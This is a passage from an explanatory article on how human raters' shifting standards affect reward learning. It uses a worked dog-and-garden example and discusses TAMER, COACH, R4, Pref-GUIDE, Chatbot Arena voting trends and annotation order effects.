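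People who had learned to compare total rewards made choices that fit the total-reward model more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed relatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that such choices leave out. All the participants had learned the task's true rewards beforehand, whereas in practice the purpose of collecting feedback is to discover what people value.

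The two kinds of choice can complement each other. Someone comparing outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing, while someone comparing decisions may say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both kinds.

### Reading ratings as ranks

Another option is to keep ratings but use only their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) argues that a comparison provides only one bit of information and doesn't let people say that both attempts are poor. Its method, R4, lets people put each clip into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". R4 assumes that every clip in a higher class is better than every clip in a lower one, but not that the classes are evenly spaced.

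At each training step, R4 takes one clip from each class, predicts their total rewards, and ranks the clips by these predictions. It then adjusts the reward model to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted ranks and the classes the person assigned. Suppose the person put three clips in classes 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero when the model swaps the ranks of the first and third clips.

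Eight people tested R4 by rating clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both. They chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They could also extend the scale during the task, for example by adding −1 when a clip was worse than anything they had rated 0. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each person, so one person's 3 did not have to mean the same as another's. On average, R4 clearly outperformed an earlier method that divides predicted rewards into fixed ranges, one for each class. The last five participants also rated their workload and found the task easy, with an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

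Participants in the study gave only ratings, so it does not show that people's ratings are better than their comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 against three comparison-based methods, but with simulated feedback. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three of six tasks and reached higher final performance in four. The simulated ratings came directly from the tasks' true rewards, so they had none of the inconsistency that led Christiano and colleagues to prefer comparisons.

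Kharyal and colleagues recognise that people adjust their standards over time, so R4 can add or merge classes during training. Adding a class below 0 preserves the order of the earlier ratings, but a change in what counts as "good" disrupts it. If the owner called the detour "good" in spring and the shortest route only "neutral" in summer, R4 would rank the detour above the shortest route. Participants rated clips drawn at random from finished training runs, so the study did not test how people rate a learner while they watch it improve.

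## When a moving standard misleads the learner

An owner who calls the detour "good" in spring and the shortest route only "neutral" in summer may have preferred the shortest route all along. Whether such ratings mislead a learner depends on how it uses them. To see why, write each rating as

f = v(x) − b,

where v(x) is the worth of behaviour x and b is the owner's standard at that moment. In the garden, trampling is still worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, and only b moves. Real ratings also contain careless errors, but it helps to leave these out at first.

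### Averaging ratings from different months

Suppose the learner stores every rating and computes an average for each route. Early on, when b is 0, the owner rates eight detours and gives each one +6. By the time the dog discovers the shortest route, b has risen to 9. The owner then rates two more detours and two walks along the shortest route.

| Route | Worth | Early ratings (b = 0) | Late ratings (b = 9) | Average |
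|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | eight of +6 | two of −3 | +4.2 |
| Shortest route | 10 | none | two of +1 | +1 |

The late ratings correctly put the shortest route 4 points ahead, but the averages put the detour 3.2 points ahead. A route's average rating is its worth minus the average standard the owner held when rating it. That average standard is 1.8 for the detour and 9 for the shortest route. The 7.2-point gap between the standards is larger than the 4-point difference in worth, so the averages rank the routes in the wrong order.

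Averaging would do no harm if the owner had rated both routes equally often under each standard. With one early and one late rating each, the detour would average 1.5 and the shortest route 5.5, which is the right difference. But a learner that improves behaves worst early, when the standard is low, and best late, when the standard is high, so the error tends to favour the worse behaviour.

A reward model has the same problem if it learns to predict ratings by regression, which adjusts the model to reduce its average squared error. The prediction that minimizes this error for each route is that route's average rating.

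### Back and forth

The dog now goes back to the detour. If the owner judges each walk against the previous one, the first return earns 6 − 10 = −4 and each repeat earns 0. The detour's average reward falls slowly, dropping below +1 only after about 29 detours.

The dog then switches to the shortest route and earns 10 − 6 = +4, followed by zeros. After five walks, the average for the shortest route has fallen below the detour's, and the dog switches back. Each return takes 4 points off the detour's total, which started at 42. The total therefore becomes negative on the eleventh and last return, which comes after more than a thousand walks.

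Giving more weight to recent ratings shortens this process. Knox and Stone (2008) recommended this weighting in *TAMER*, their first paper on the method. With TAMER's update and a step size of 0.2, the dog in this example returns to the detour for six walks, later for one more, and then stays on the shortest route.

However, the dog's preference for the shortest route is fragile. The prediction for that route sinks towards 0 as the zeros accumulate, while the prediction for the detour stays at about −0.13. A single −1 given carelessly for the shortest route could then send the dog back to the detour.

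Recent ratings also help only with behaviour the learner still tries while the trainer is giving feedback. In the same paper's Tetris experiment, most trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game. If the dog's owner also stopped, any route the dog had last tried in spring would keep its generous spring rating.

### A reward that undoes a lesson

When a learner follows recent ratings, praise can even make its behavior worse. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by using TAMER to train a TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first taught it to stay, using many rapid rewards with the ball alone, and then to drive forward with the cylinder alone. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward.

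Here is an example of how this can happen, with invented numbers. Suppose the robot's model has two features, one for each object, and each feature is 1 when its object is in view. TAMER adds up rapid rewards, so after the first lesson the action of staying has a weight of 10 on the ball. After the second, the action of driving forward has a weight of 6 on the cylinder. All other weights are 0, and the step size is 0.25.

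1. With both objects in view, TAMER predicts 10 for staying and 6 for driving forward, so the robot stays.
2. The trainer gives a single +1. The error is 1 − 10 = −9.
3. TAMER changes both of the weights for staying by 0.25 × (−9) = −2.25. The weight on the ball falls to 7.75 and the weight on the cylinder to −2.25.
4. The prediction for staying is now 7.75 − 2.25 = 5.5. This is less than 6, so the robot drives forward.

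TAMER treats silence as missing data, but it treats a reward of +1 as evidence that the action is worth 1, so any reward smaller than the prediction weakens the behaviour. In COACH, +1 always makes the action more likely. Praise often fades as a learner improves, and this alone can cause the problem, since the trainer in this example never scolded the robot.

The researchers designed this scenario to make TAMER fail, so it shows how unlearning happens but not how often. They also compared learning rules in a simulated grid, using a program as the trainer, and ran each combination 99 times. When the program praised correct actions by a fixed rule, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Q-learning, a standard reward-maximising algorithm, did badly because of reward cycles, which can arise even when the trainer's standard stays the same.

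When the program instead gave the exact advantage of each action over the learner's current policy, COACH did best. In 14% of runs, Q-learning still performed poorly after 100 attempts at the task. TAMER failed to improve at all in 29% of its runs.

These TAMER failures had a different cause from the robot's. The simulated version multiplied each reaction by the step size and added the result to a running total without subtracting its prediction, so mild praise could never lower the total. Adding up ratings can still mislead a learner. In the garden, for example, the detour would total 42 and the shortest route 2.

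### Learning from each rating once

A learner can avoid these errors by adjusting its policy after each rating and then discarding the rating, as COACH does. Leaving out the learning rate, the average update at the gate is Σ ∇π(a) (v(a) − b), summed over the dog's possible actions. The standard b cancels because the terms ∇π(a) add up to zero, so the owner can change it after every walk without changing the direction of the dog's average update.

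If the owner also starts to exaggerate, so that every rating doubles, the updates become twice as large but still point in the same direction. The standard can depend on every earlier walk, but it must not depend on the dog's current action.

This condition can fail when one reaction also updates earlier actions, as it does through COACH's eligibility trace. Suppose a good first step raises the owner's expectations, so the second step gets a cooler reaction. The trace counts part of that reaction against the first step. If the owner gives exact advantages, the effect averages out, but an owner whose expectations rise too far will discourage good starts. The risk is small if the trace fades within a second or two, but larger if it lasts for minutes, as did the one MacGlashan and colleagues used for their +4 button.

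### Reusing old ratings

People give few ratings, so it is wasteful to use each one only once. The learner can reuse an old rating without bringing back the problem of the standard if it also stored the probability of the action at the time, π_old(a). It multiplies each old update by the ratio π(a)/π_old(a), so that actions it now takes more often count for more. The average update is then

Σ π_old(a) × π(a)/π_old(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a) × (v(a) − b) = Σ ∇π(a) (v(a) − b).

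The old probabilities cancel, leaving the same expression as before, and b disappears for the same reason. This works separately for each period, so the ratings can come from periods with different standards.

For example, suppose the dog used to take the detour on 80% of its walks and the shortest route on 20%, and now takes each half the time. The ratios are 0.625 for the detour and 2.5 for the shortest route. With softmax, a rating f for the shortest route changes that route's preference score by +0.5f, and a rating for the detour changes it by −0.5f. If b was 0, the average change with the ratios is

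0.8 × 0.625 × (−0.5) × 6 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 × 10 = −1.5 + 2.5 = +1.

| Average change in the score for the shortest route | b was 0 | b was 9 |
|---|---|---|
| With the ratios | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Without the ratios | −1.4 | +1.3 |

Without the ratios, the early praise makes the dog less likely to take the shortest route, because most of the praise went to the more common detour.

With the ratios, a stored +6 for the detour does no harm on average, even if the owner would now give −3 for the same walk, provided the dog had some chance of taking every route at the time. If the dog took only detours in spring, the ratios can't make up for the missing ratings of the shortest route. The spring ratings would then change the score for the shortest route by −1.5 if b was 0 and by +0.75 if b was 9, so the standard matters again. Rare actions also make the method unstable. If a route's probability has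 risen from 1% to 50%, the ratio is 50, and one careless rating counts fifty times.

Similar weights could correct the averages in the first example if the dog had tried both routes in both periods. Dividing each rating's weight by the probability of the action at the time makes each period count equally for every route. Ordinary regression does not do this. Training a policy by policy gradient on the reward model's predictions doesn't solve the problem either, because the average standard inside those predictions is 1.8 for the detour and 9 for the shortest route, so it no longer cancels.

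Programmed rewards can cause a similar problem if they change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a stored reward then depends on when the learner collected it. For rewards based on a changing potential, a programmer can store the potentials with each step and reconstruct the reward exactly. Even then, a learner that mixes steps from different periods has to predict a target that keeps changing. A human trainer's rewards can't be reconstructed this way, because the trainer does not record b.

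### Subtracting ratings given close together

Pref-GUIDE, the method by Ji and Chen described earlier, removes the standard by comparing ratings given within five seconds of each other. If the standard moves from b₁ to b₂ in between, the difference is

f₁ − f₂ = v₁ − v₂ − (b₁ − b₂).

Only the change in the standard between the two ratings remains. If the standard rises steadily by 9 points over ten minutes, it rises by only 0.075 points in five seconds, which is negligible next to the 4-point difference between the routes.

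The ratings came from tests of GUIDE (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the earlier method that learns from them directly. Fifty people with no training in the tasks or the algorithm gave the ratings on a scale from −1 to +1. The games were bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek against a programmed opponent. The learner added each rating to the game's own reward, after allowing one or two seconds for the person's reaction, and maximised the total with a discount factor of 0.99. After ten minutes, the reward model took over from the person.

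GUIDE treats a rating as a fixed function of the situation and the action, although Zhang and colleagues say that "human evaluation criteria often evolve during training". Even so, in the treasure and hide-and-seek games, learners trained by the 15 people with the highest cognitive test scores had success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without human feedback. Across all 50 people, GUIDE beat an improved version of TAMER by up to 40 percentage points in these two games. In bowling, all the methods performed similarly.

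A moving standard therefore does not always ruin a learner that treats ratings as reward. Standards may not have moved far in ten minutes. The game's own reward may also have limited the damage, because it did not depend on anyone's expectations.

Pref-GUIDE changes only the training after the person leaves, when its reward model guides the learner for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the other games. With the 15 highest scorers, performance dropped when Ji and Chen stopped counting very close ratings as ties.

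With feedback from all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. A possible reason is that subtracting one rating from another removes a slow change in the standard but combines the careless errors in both ratings. If the errors are independent and equally large, the difference has twice the variance of a single rating. Suppose one clip is worth 0.2 points more than another, and a person's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. About one comparison in seven will then favour the wrong clip, even though Pref-GUIDE counts differences below 0.1 as ties. Someone who rates carelessly but keeps a steady standard may therefore teach more through ratings than through differences between them.

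Ji and Chen's voting method reduces these errors. It trains the final reward model on the share of votes for each clip, so a narrow majority counts as weaker evidence than a clear one. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, voting beat a reward that experts designed by hand. Training a single model on everyone's data worked well in bowling but did worse than voting in the other two games, where people's judgements of similar clips conflicted more.

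Short windows also leave some behaviours unconnected. Suppose the dog alternates between trampling and the detour in spring, and between the detour and the shortest route in summer. With b at 0 in spring and 9 in summer, the detour scores 6 points more than trampling in spring, and the shortest route scores 4 points more than the detour in summer. Because the detour appears in both seasons, the learner can add these differences and conclude that the shortest route is worth 10 points more than trampling. But if the dog takes only the detour in spring and only the shortest route in summer, no window contains both. The learner then has to rely on features that the two routes share with other behaviour, or on someone rating the same reference walk in both seasons.

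### Drift or noise?

Ji and Chen base their finding that people rate near-identical clips differently on a set of plots. They used an image model to turn each clip into a list of numbers, then placed similar clips close together on a map and coloured them by rating. Neighbouring clips had mismatched ratings, though this was less obvious in bowling. They also picked eight clips per game from one person's session and compared each with the most similar clip at least 100 time steps away.

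These plots cannot rule out lapses of attention as the cause. The map does not show when the person rated each clip, and the matched pairs include no similar clips rated close together in time. If the standard drifts, ratings of similar clips should differ more the further apart in time they were made, whereas differences that are only noise should not depend on that gap.

People can be inconsistent without seeing a learner improve. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues asked one group of online workers to label a robot's behaviour on a scale and another group to label it with only two options. When people labelled the same data again, those using the scale were less consistent. Yu and colleagues still found that ratings on a scale helped the robot learn when the algorithm handled them properly.

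The benefit of the five-second windows is better evidence of drift than the plots are, because purely random errors would be just as large within a window as across the whole session. But clips from the same five seconds also tend to show the same part of the maze, which may make their ratings easier to compare. Short windows would also help if the person's standard varied with their mood rather than with the learner's performance.

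## Whether people's standards really move

Ratings of a system that is still learning rarely provide a clean test of whether people's standards move, because the system's behaviour keeps changing. The best evidence comes from people rating things that don't learn from the ratings, such as recordings of computer voices, finished translations and old versions of chatbots.

### Where a standard comes from

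Chen and colleagues base their study of Chatbot Arena on psychological theories in which people judge a thing by comparing it with others they have experienced. The theories differ on which experiences count, and therefore on how fast people's standards should move.

In Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), a person's standard combines all their past experiences of the same kind. We can simplify this to a plain average. If the dog's owner has seen ten walks through the flowerbeds and ten detours, the standard is 3, and another detour earns 6 − 3 = +3. After twenty more walks, all along the shortest route, the standard is 6.5 and a detour earns −0.5, though one more walk hardly changes the average of forty walks.

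Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) concerns the labels people choose, such as "good" or "poor". The label depends on where a thing lies between the worst and the best that the person has in mind, and on how many of the others it beats:

J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is an item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. F is the share of the other items that rank below it, and w is the weight on the range. In this example, w is 0.5. If the owner has in mind only trampling (worth 0) and the detour (worth 6), the detour gets the top label, J = 1. Once the owner has also seen the shortest route (worth 10), the detour's R is 0.6, its F is 0.5 and its J is 0.55. If the owner then forgets about the trampling, the detour becomes the worst walk the owner has in mind, and its J falls to 0.

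Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater proposed in 2005 that people judge an item by comparing it with the ones they have met most recently. In the extreme case, the standard is the previous walk, so it can jump from 0 to 10 overnight.

### The same voices, lower scores

Researchers who build computer voices usually ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) and report the average. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) collected recordings from 187 systems, mostly entries in competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and some natural speech. They had 304 new listeners each rate one recording from every system. Within each competition, the new ranking closely matched the old one, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but the scores typically differed from the originals by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

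In a follow-up, *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) ran new tests with only the best 93 of the 187 systems, then the best 46, 23 and 11. The top entry from the 2011 competition had scored 4.12 among all 187 systems, but it scored about 3.2 among the best 23 and about 2.8 among the best 11, five of which were natural speech. No listener in the original test had given any of these 11 systems the lowest score, but many listeners in the 11-system test did.

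This is roughly what range-frequency theory predicts, but the listeners did not stretch their scale completely. Even in the smallest test they chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. Part of the drop may also come from the change in listeners, who were native Japanese speakers in the original test and native English speakers in the later ones. That can't explain the further fall from 3.2 to 2.8, since both of those tests used English speakers.

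The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate leading systems from 2013 alongside modern ones, and the old systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013. Cooper and Yamagishi also point to published scores for the Tacotron 2 system, which fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022, but they warn that these tests differed in too many ways to compare directly.

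These studies show that a rating depends on what else the listener hears. They don't show that anyone's standard changed over time, because each test used different listeners and supplied its own context.

### Unchanged chatbots, harsher verdicts

Chen and colleagues could follow the same people for months using the public record of votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on models that do not change: dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and models whose weights (internal numbers) anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

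Better models joined the site all the time, so a simple average over all votes would mix changes in the models with changes in the voters. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own baseline:

chance of "both are bad" = baseline of the pair + β × months since May 2023.

The baseline accounts for how good the two models are, so the slope β depends only on how verdicts on the same pair changed. β was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. On average, "both are bad" made up 17.1% of votes.

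A simpler check gives a similar answer. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For every one of these pairs, voters rejected both answers more often in the later period, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came about five months after the earlier ones on average, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

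Across the whole site, voters' rejection rate hardly changed even though the models improved. It was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, while a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When voters picked a winner between January and August 2024, they picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, and the data are compatible with a total change of at most about 1.9 points in either direction, while rejections rose by about 14 points.

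The evidence for a stable ranking is weaker for 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months and never fully recovered. It is hard to say why, because there were few votes then and they covered only a small set of early models.

A rise in rejections could also come from a change in who votes. Chen and colleagues tested this in several ways:

| Comparison | Change in "both are bad", points per month |
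|---|---|
| Same pair, all voters | +1.71 |
| Same voter over at least a month | +1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair, at least a month apart | +2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

If only the mix of voters had changed, the second and third rows would be near zero. The third row is closest to the case of an owner who judges the same detour in March and in June, but it is based on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

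The last row shows that newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier newcomers. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere, or the people who joined in 2024 may have been harder to please from the start. The average voter in the study cast only about three of these votes, so most people can't have learned from Arena alone what to expect.

### Correcting with other models' votes

If everyone's standard rises together, researchers can use votes on some unchanged models to measure how far it has risen, then subtract that amount from the votes on others. Suppose we want to know whether model X has become worse. The table shows invented shares of "both are bad" votes for one pair that includes X and two pairs that don't.

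| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Models C and D | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| Average change since January | 0 | +5 | +9 |
| Models X and Y | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| Models X and Y, corrected | 15% | 15% | 17% |

1. For each pair without X, calculate the change since January. By April these are +4 and +6, and by July +8 and +10.
2. Average the changes for each month. These averages, +5 and +9, are the *month effects*.
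3. Subtract each month effect from the share for X and Y in the same month.

X seems to get worse by 11 points in six months (about 1.8 a month) before the correction, but by only 2 points (about 0.3 a month) after it. The calculation leaves out every pair that contains X, because otherwise a real decline in X would enter the month effects and the correction would remove part of it. It uses changes within pairs because the set of pairs on the site changes over time. If C and D had joined only in April, the average share would have jumped from 10% to 20% that month, mostly because C and D are a weaker pair.

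Chen and colleagues did this for eighteen models with at least 10,000 votes each, using a regression to combine pairs that were present in different months. Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the models, and the average rise across all eighteen was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

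Subtracting the same number of points from every pair works only if the shift is about equally large for strong and weak models. It was on Arena, where rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. It may not be elsewhere, because a higher threshold has little effect on answers that are far above it or that everyone was already rejecting.

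The frozen models also answered new questions every month. Chen and colleagues suggest saved answers to fixed questions would be a stricter reference. In the garden, the owner could rate the same recording of a detour in spring and in summer. If it gets +6 and then −3, the standard has risen by 9, and adding 9 to all the summer ratings puts them on the spring scale. Even a fixed reference may not keep a scale completely steady. In an experiment Cooper and Yamagishi describe, listeners heard the same reference recordings in every test, and their scores still depended on how good the other recordings were.

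### Other explanations for the rise

The correction works well because something affected all the models at once. The cause could be a change in voters' standards, but harder questions or a change to the website would also affect every model, and the correction would remove those effects too. Showing that standards rose requires ruling out these other causes separately.

The record includes each question's language, length, and labels for features such as mathematics, code and complexity, but not the text of the questions or answers. Adjusting for these features lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and on easy questions in English it is still 1.30. But the features explain just 2% of the variation in votes within pairs, so they are a crude measure of how hard a question is. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if unrecorded features were related to time in the same way as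 the recorded ones, all features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation to remove the trend completely. If they explained 10%, the trend would be about 1.0 instead of 1.7. Harder questions could therefore account for a good part of the rise, though probably not all of it.

The best way to check whether people's standards move would be to follow identical questions over time. The closest substitute is a set of votes on questions that many people asked. The trend in those votes was 1.61, but its standard error of 0.96 is too large to be sure of any rise.

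Companies might also have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, for example by adding hidden instructions. Such changes would often alter the length of its answers, but rejections still rose by 1.16 points a month for pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length. Changes to the website don't seem to explain the rise either, because rejections also rose in the periods between those changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on which changes count. The direction of the trend is much more certain than its size.

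These data identify voters by network address. People in an office or a household can share an address, and one person can use several. If a university's address passed from enthusiastic students to sceptical ones, it would look like one person who had grown harsher. This seems unlikely to explain the whole rise within voters, but these data are not enough to rule it out for any particular address.

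The votes also don't show whether voters raised their threshold or looked more closely. An owner who rejects the detour in June may now accept only the shortest route, or may have noticed for the first time that the dog treads on the daisies. In the formula f = v − b from earlier, the first change raises b and the second lowers v. The difference matters because a change in b cancels when the owner compares two walks, but a change in v may not, since the shortest route doesn't pass the daisies. The stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, which suggests that if voters did look more closely, they found about as many new faults in strong models as in weak ones.

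The data also don't show why standards rose. The average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months. Arena's voters also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and other people may adapt more slowly. Standards can also fall. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average scores rose sharply without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

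### From one item to the next

If people compare each thing with the one before, Arena voters should judge a pair of models more harshly after seeing an excellent model. Chen and colleagues found no such effect in a test that is close to an experiment, because the site picks the models. When the better model in the previous vote was 100 points stronger on the site's rating scale, rejections in the next vote changed by −0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09. When they compared each voter only with themselves, the change was −0.25, so voters were, if anything, slightly milder after a strong model.

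This fits a standard that moves slowly. From month to month, rejections of the same pair rose by 7.3 points for every 100 points of improvement in the average model. The first estimate allows a rise of at most about 0.07 points after a single vote, which is 1% of 7.3. If voters' standards were following the average model, one vote would move a voter's standard at most about a hundredth of the way towards what the voter had just seen.

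Studies of paid annotators do find effects of the previous item, but these often go in the opposite direction from the one that a rising standard would suggest. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each annotator's score from the quality of the item and the score the annotator had given just before:

score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × quality.

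They estimated quality from expert labels, or from the average rating from at least fifteen annotators. If people judged each item by itself, β₁ would be zero. A negative β₁ could mean contrast, where a good item makes the next one look worse. A positive β₁ means each score drifts towards the previous one, which psychologists call *assimilation*.

Reliable annotators who rated translations on a 100-point scale had a small positive β₁ of 0.03. They scored translations 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good one than after a bad one. β₁ fell with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a batch of 100 to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need time to settle on how to use the scale.

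Contrast appeared only in tasks with two possible answers, such as judging which of two events happened first. In that task, careful annotators had about 43% lower odds of giving an answer if they had just given it. But such questions have a correct answer, so this may have little to do with standards. People who expect each answer about half the time may feel that the other one is due, as gamblers do after a run of red. When judging emotions in news headlines, the reliable annotators showed no significant effect in either direction.

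Later work is just as mixed. *Affective Priming Score* describes an experiment in which people tended to label a neutral face with the emotion of the face before it, which is assimilation. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, interviewed an annotator who reported the opposite effect, that a text seemed more objective after several opinionated ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that recent spoken chatbot answers affect the ratings of later ones, and recommends varying the order.

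Arena and the annotation studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. The translation scores and the slightly milder votes after a strong model show an effect in the same direction. The situations also differ, since an annotator may rate a hundred translations in quick succession, whereas an Arena voter writes a new question each time and sees two answers side by side. Effects of the previous item matter less for a learner if the order is random, because they then act like random error. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, these effects don't average out. Mathur and colleagues still found a difference of 0.12 standard deviations after averaging fifteen people's scores.

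Over a session, judgements can drift for reasons unrelated to quality. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, had 908 annotators label up to 50 tweets each. They were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect boredom or tiredness. The annotators may also have grown used to offensive language, as adaptation-level theory would predict. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone who labelled a given batch saw the tweets in the same order.

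Hidden repeats, where annotators unknowingly label the same example twice, directly test whether their standards move. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which examples of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying, and 80 examples came up twice. One annotator gave 61 of them the same label both times and changed the rest in both directions about equally often, which looks like random error. The other gave 67 the same label. This annotator marked examples as annoying at a steady rate within each of two batches, labelled on different days, but for papers from 2026 the rate rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next. A standard can change between sessions while seeming fixed during each one. *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* (Finkelstein, Camp and Clark, 2023) also found that individual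 raters change over time, and that results are easier to reproduce when each rater does fewer tasks.

Inconsistency over months is not always drift, however. Gailit and colleagues asked two annotators to rate 250 texts again after four months. The annotators' new ratings had correlations of only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own old ratings, but 0.68 with each other. The first ratings probably contained unusually large errors, because the researchers had chosen most of these texts for having first ratings that differed wildly. The correlations therefore don't establish that both annotators had moved to a new, shared standard.

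### Teaching and judging

In the virtual-dog experiment, seeing two earlier walks was enough to change how people rated a third, a far faster shift than any on Arena. One reason may be that a teacher follows a single learner and can compare each attempt with earlier ones, while an Arena voter doesn't know which models are answering and has no reason to encourage them. A teacher may therefore judge by what they expect of that learner, which a few attempts can change, whereas a voter judges by what they expect of chatbots in general.

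Simple contrast with the previous walk does not explain the dog experiment well either. It would make the detour look worst after the shortest route, but the ratings did not show this.

If teachers compare a learner with its own past, seeing a record of its past performance should affect their feedback. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, came close to testing this. Fifty-one people trained TAMER learners to play Tetris over as many as seven days. One group saw a bar chart of how many rows the learner had cleared in each game so far. A second group saw how uncertain the learner was about each move, based on how far the position was from positions that had already received feedback. The third group saw only the game.

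| What trainers saw | Time spent training | Amount of feedback | Rows cleared per game afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the game | – | – | 927 |
| Past performance | 220% more | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 128% more | 390% more | 645 |

The differences in time and feedback were statistically significant or borderline, but the differences in performance were not. Trainers who saw past performance concentrated their feedback on similar positions, while some who saw uncertainty seemed to be trying to lower the uncertainty bar. Li and colleagues conclude that people work on whatever the display measures.

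A record of progress seems to keep trainers involved, and may counteract the decline in feedback seen in earlier studies. It is unknown whether it also makes them stricter. Li and colleagues counted reactions but did not compare how people rated the same move before and after the learner had improved. That comparison would need a recorded move, similar to Arena's frozen models, that trainers rate early in training and again later, with some learners improving in between and others staying the same. If ratings of the recording fell only among trainers whose learner had improved, the cause would be the learner's progress rather than boredom or the passage of time.

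## Whether a stable preference lies behind the ratings

A correction for a moving standard, such as adding 9 points to all the owner's summer ratings, works only if the owner's opinion of each walk stayed the same. In the formula f = v − b, the standard b can change daily, but the worth v has to stay fixed. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that people always have such a fixed opinion. They argue that researchers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

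### Answers without opinions

This argument draws on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to answer almost at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

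The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. Such a *constructed preference* partly reflects what the person cares about, but a change of wording can alter it. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate.

People may also have firm views but understand the question differently. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean "informative", another "emotionally supportive", and another "easy to act on". Someone who always reads the word the same way will give consistent answers, so asking again won't reveal the misunderstanding. Researchers would have to interview annotators about what the word means to them, or check whether particular questions work differently for different groups.

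### Choosing one and scoring the other higher

A *preference reversal* occurs when someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher score. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this with gambles in 1971. In a typical pair, one bet offers a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, perhaps because naming a price draws their attention to the size of the prize.

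Something similar could happen in the garden. Suppose the owner cares about both the flowerbeds and speed, but thinks more about the flowerbeds when choosing between two walks and more about speed when scoring them. The numbers are invented:

| | Care for flowerbeds | Speed | Value when choosing (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Value when scoring (weights 0.4 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
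| Walk B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.4 |

Subtracting the same standard from both scores still leaves B 1.4 points ahead. In this case, v itself depends on how someone asks the question. A learner that turns scores into comparisons, as Pref-GUIDE does, would learn to prefer B, while one that asks for comparisons directly would learn to prefer A. Neither is obviously the owner's real preference.

A change in a person's scoring standard can also look like a preference reversal. An owner who scores the detour +6 in spring and the shortest route +1 in summer may still choose the shortest route when comparing the two directly. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by asking for both scores in one sitting. If the scores then agree with the choice, the standard had probably changed. If they still disagree, the preference depends on whether the owner is asked to score or to choose.

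### Four types of answer

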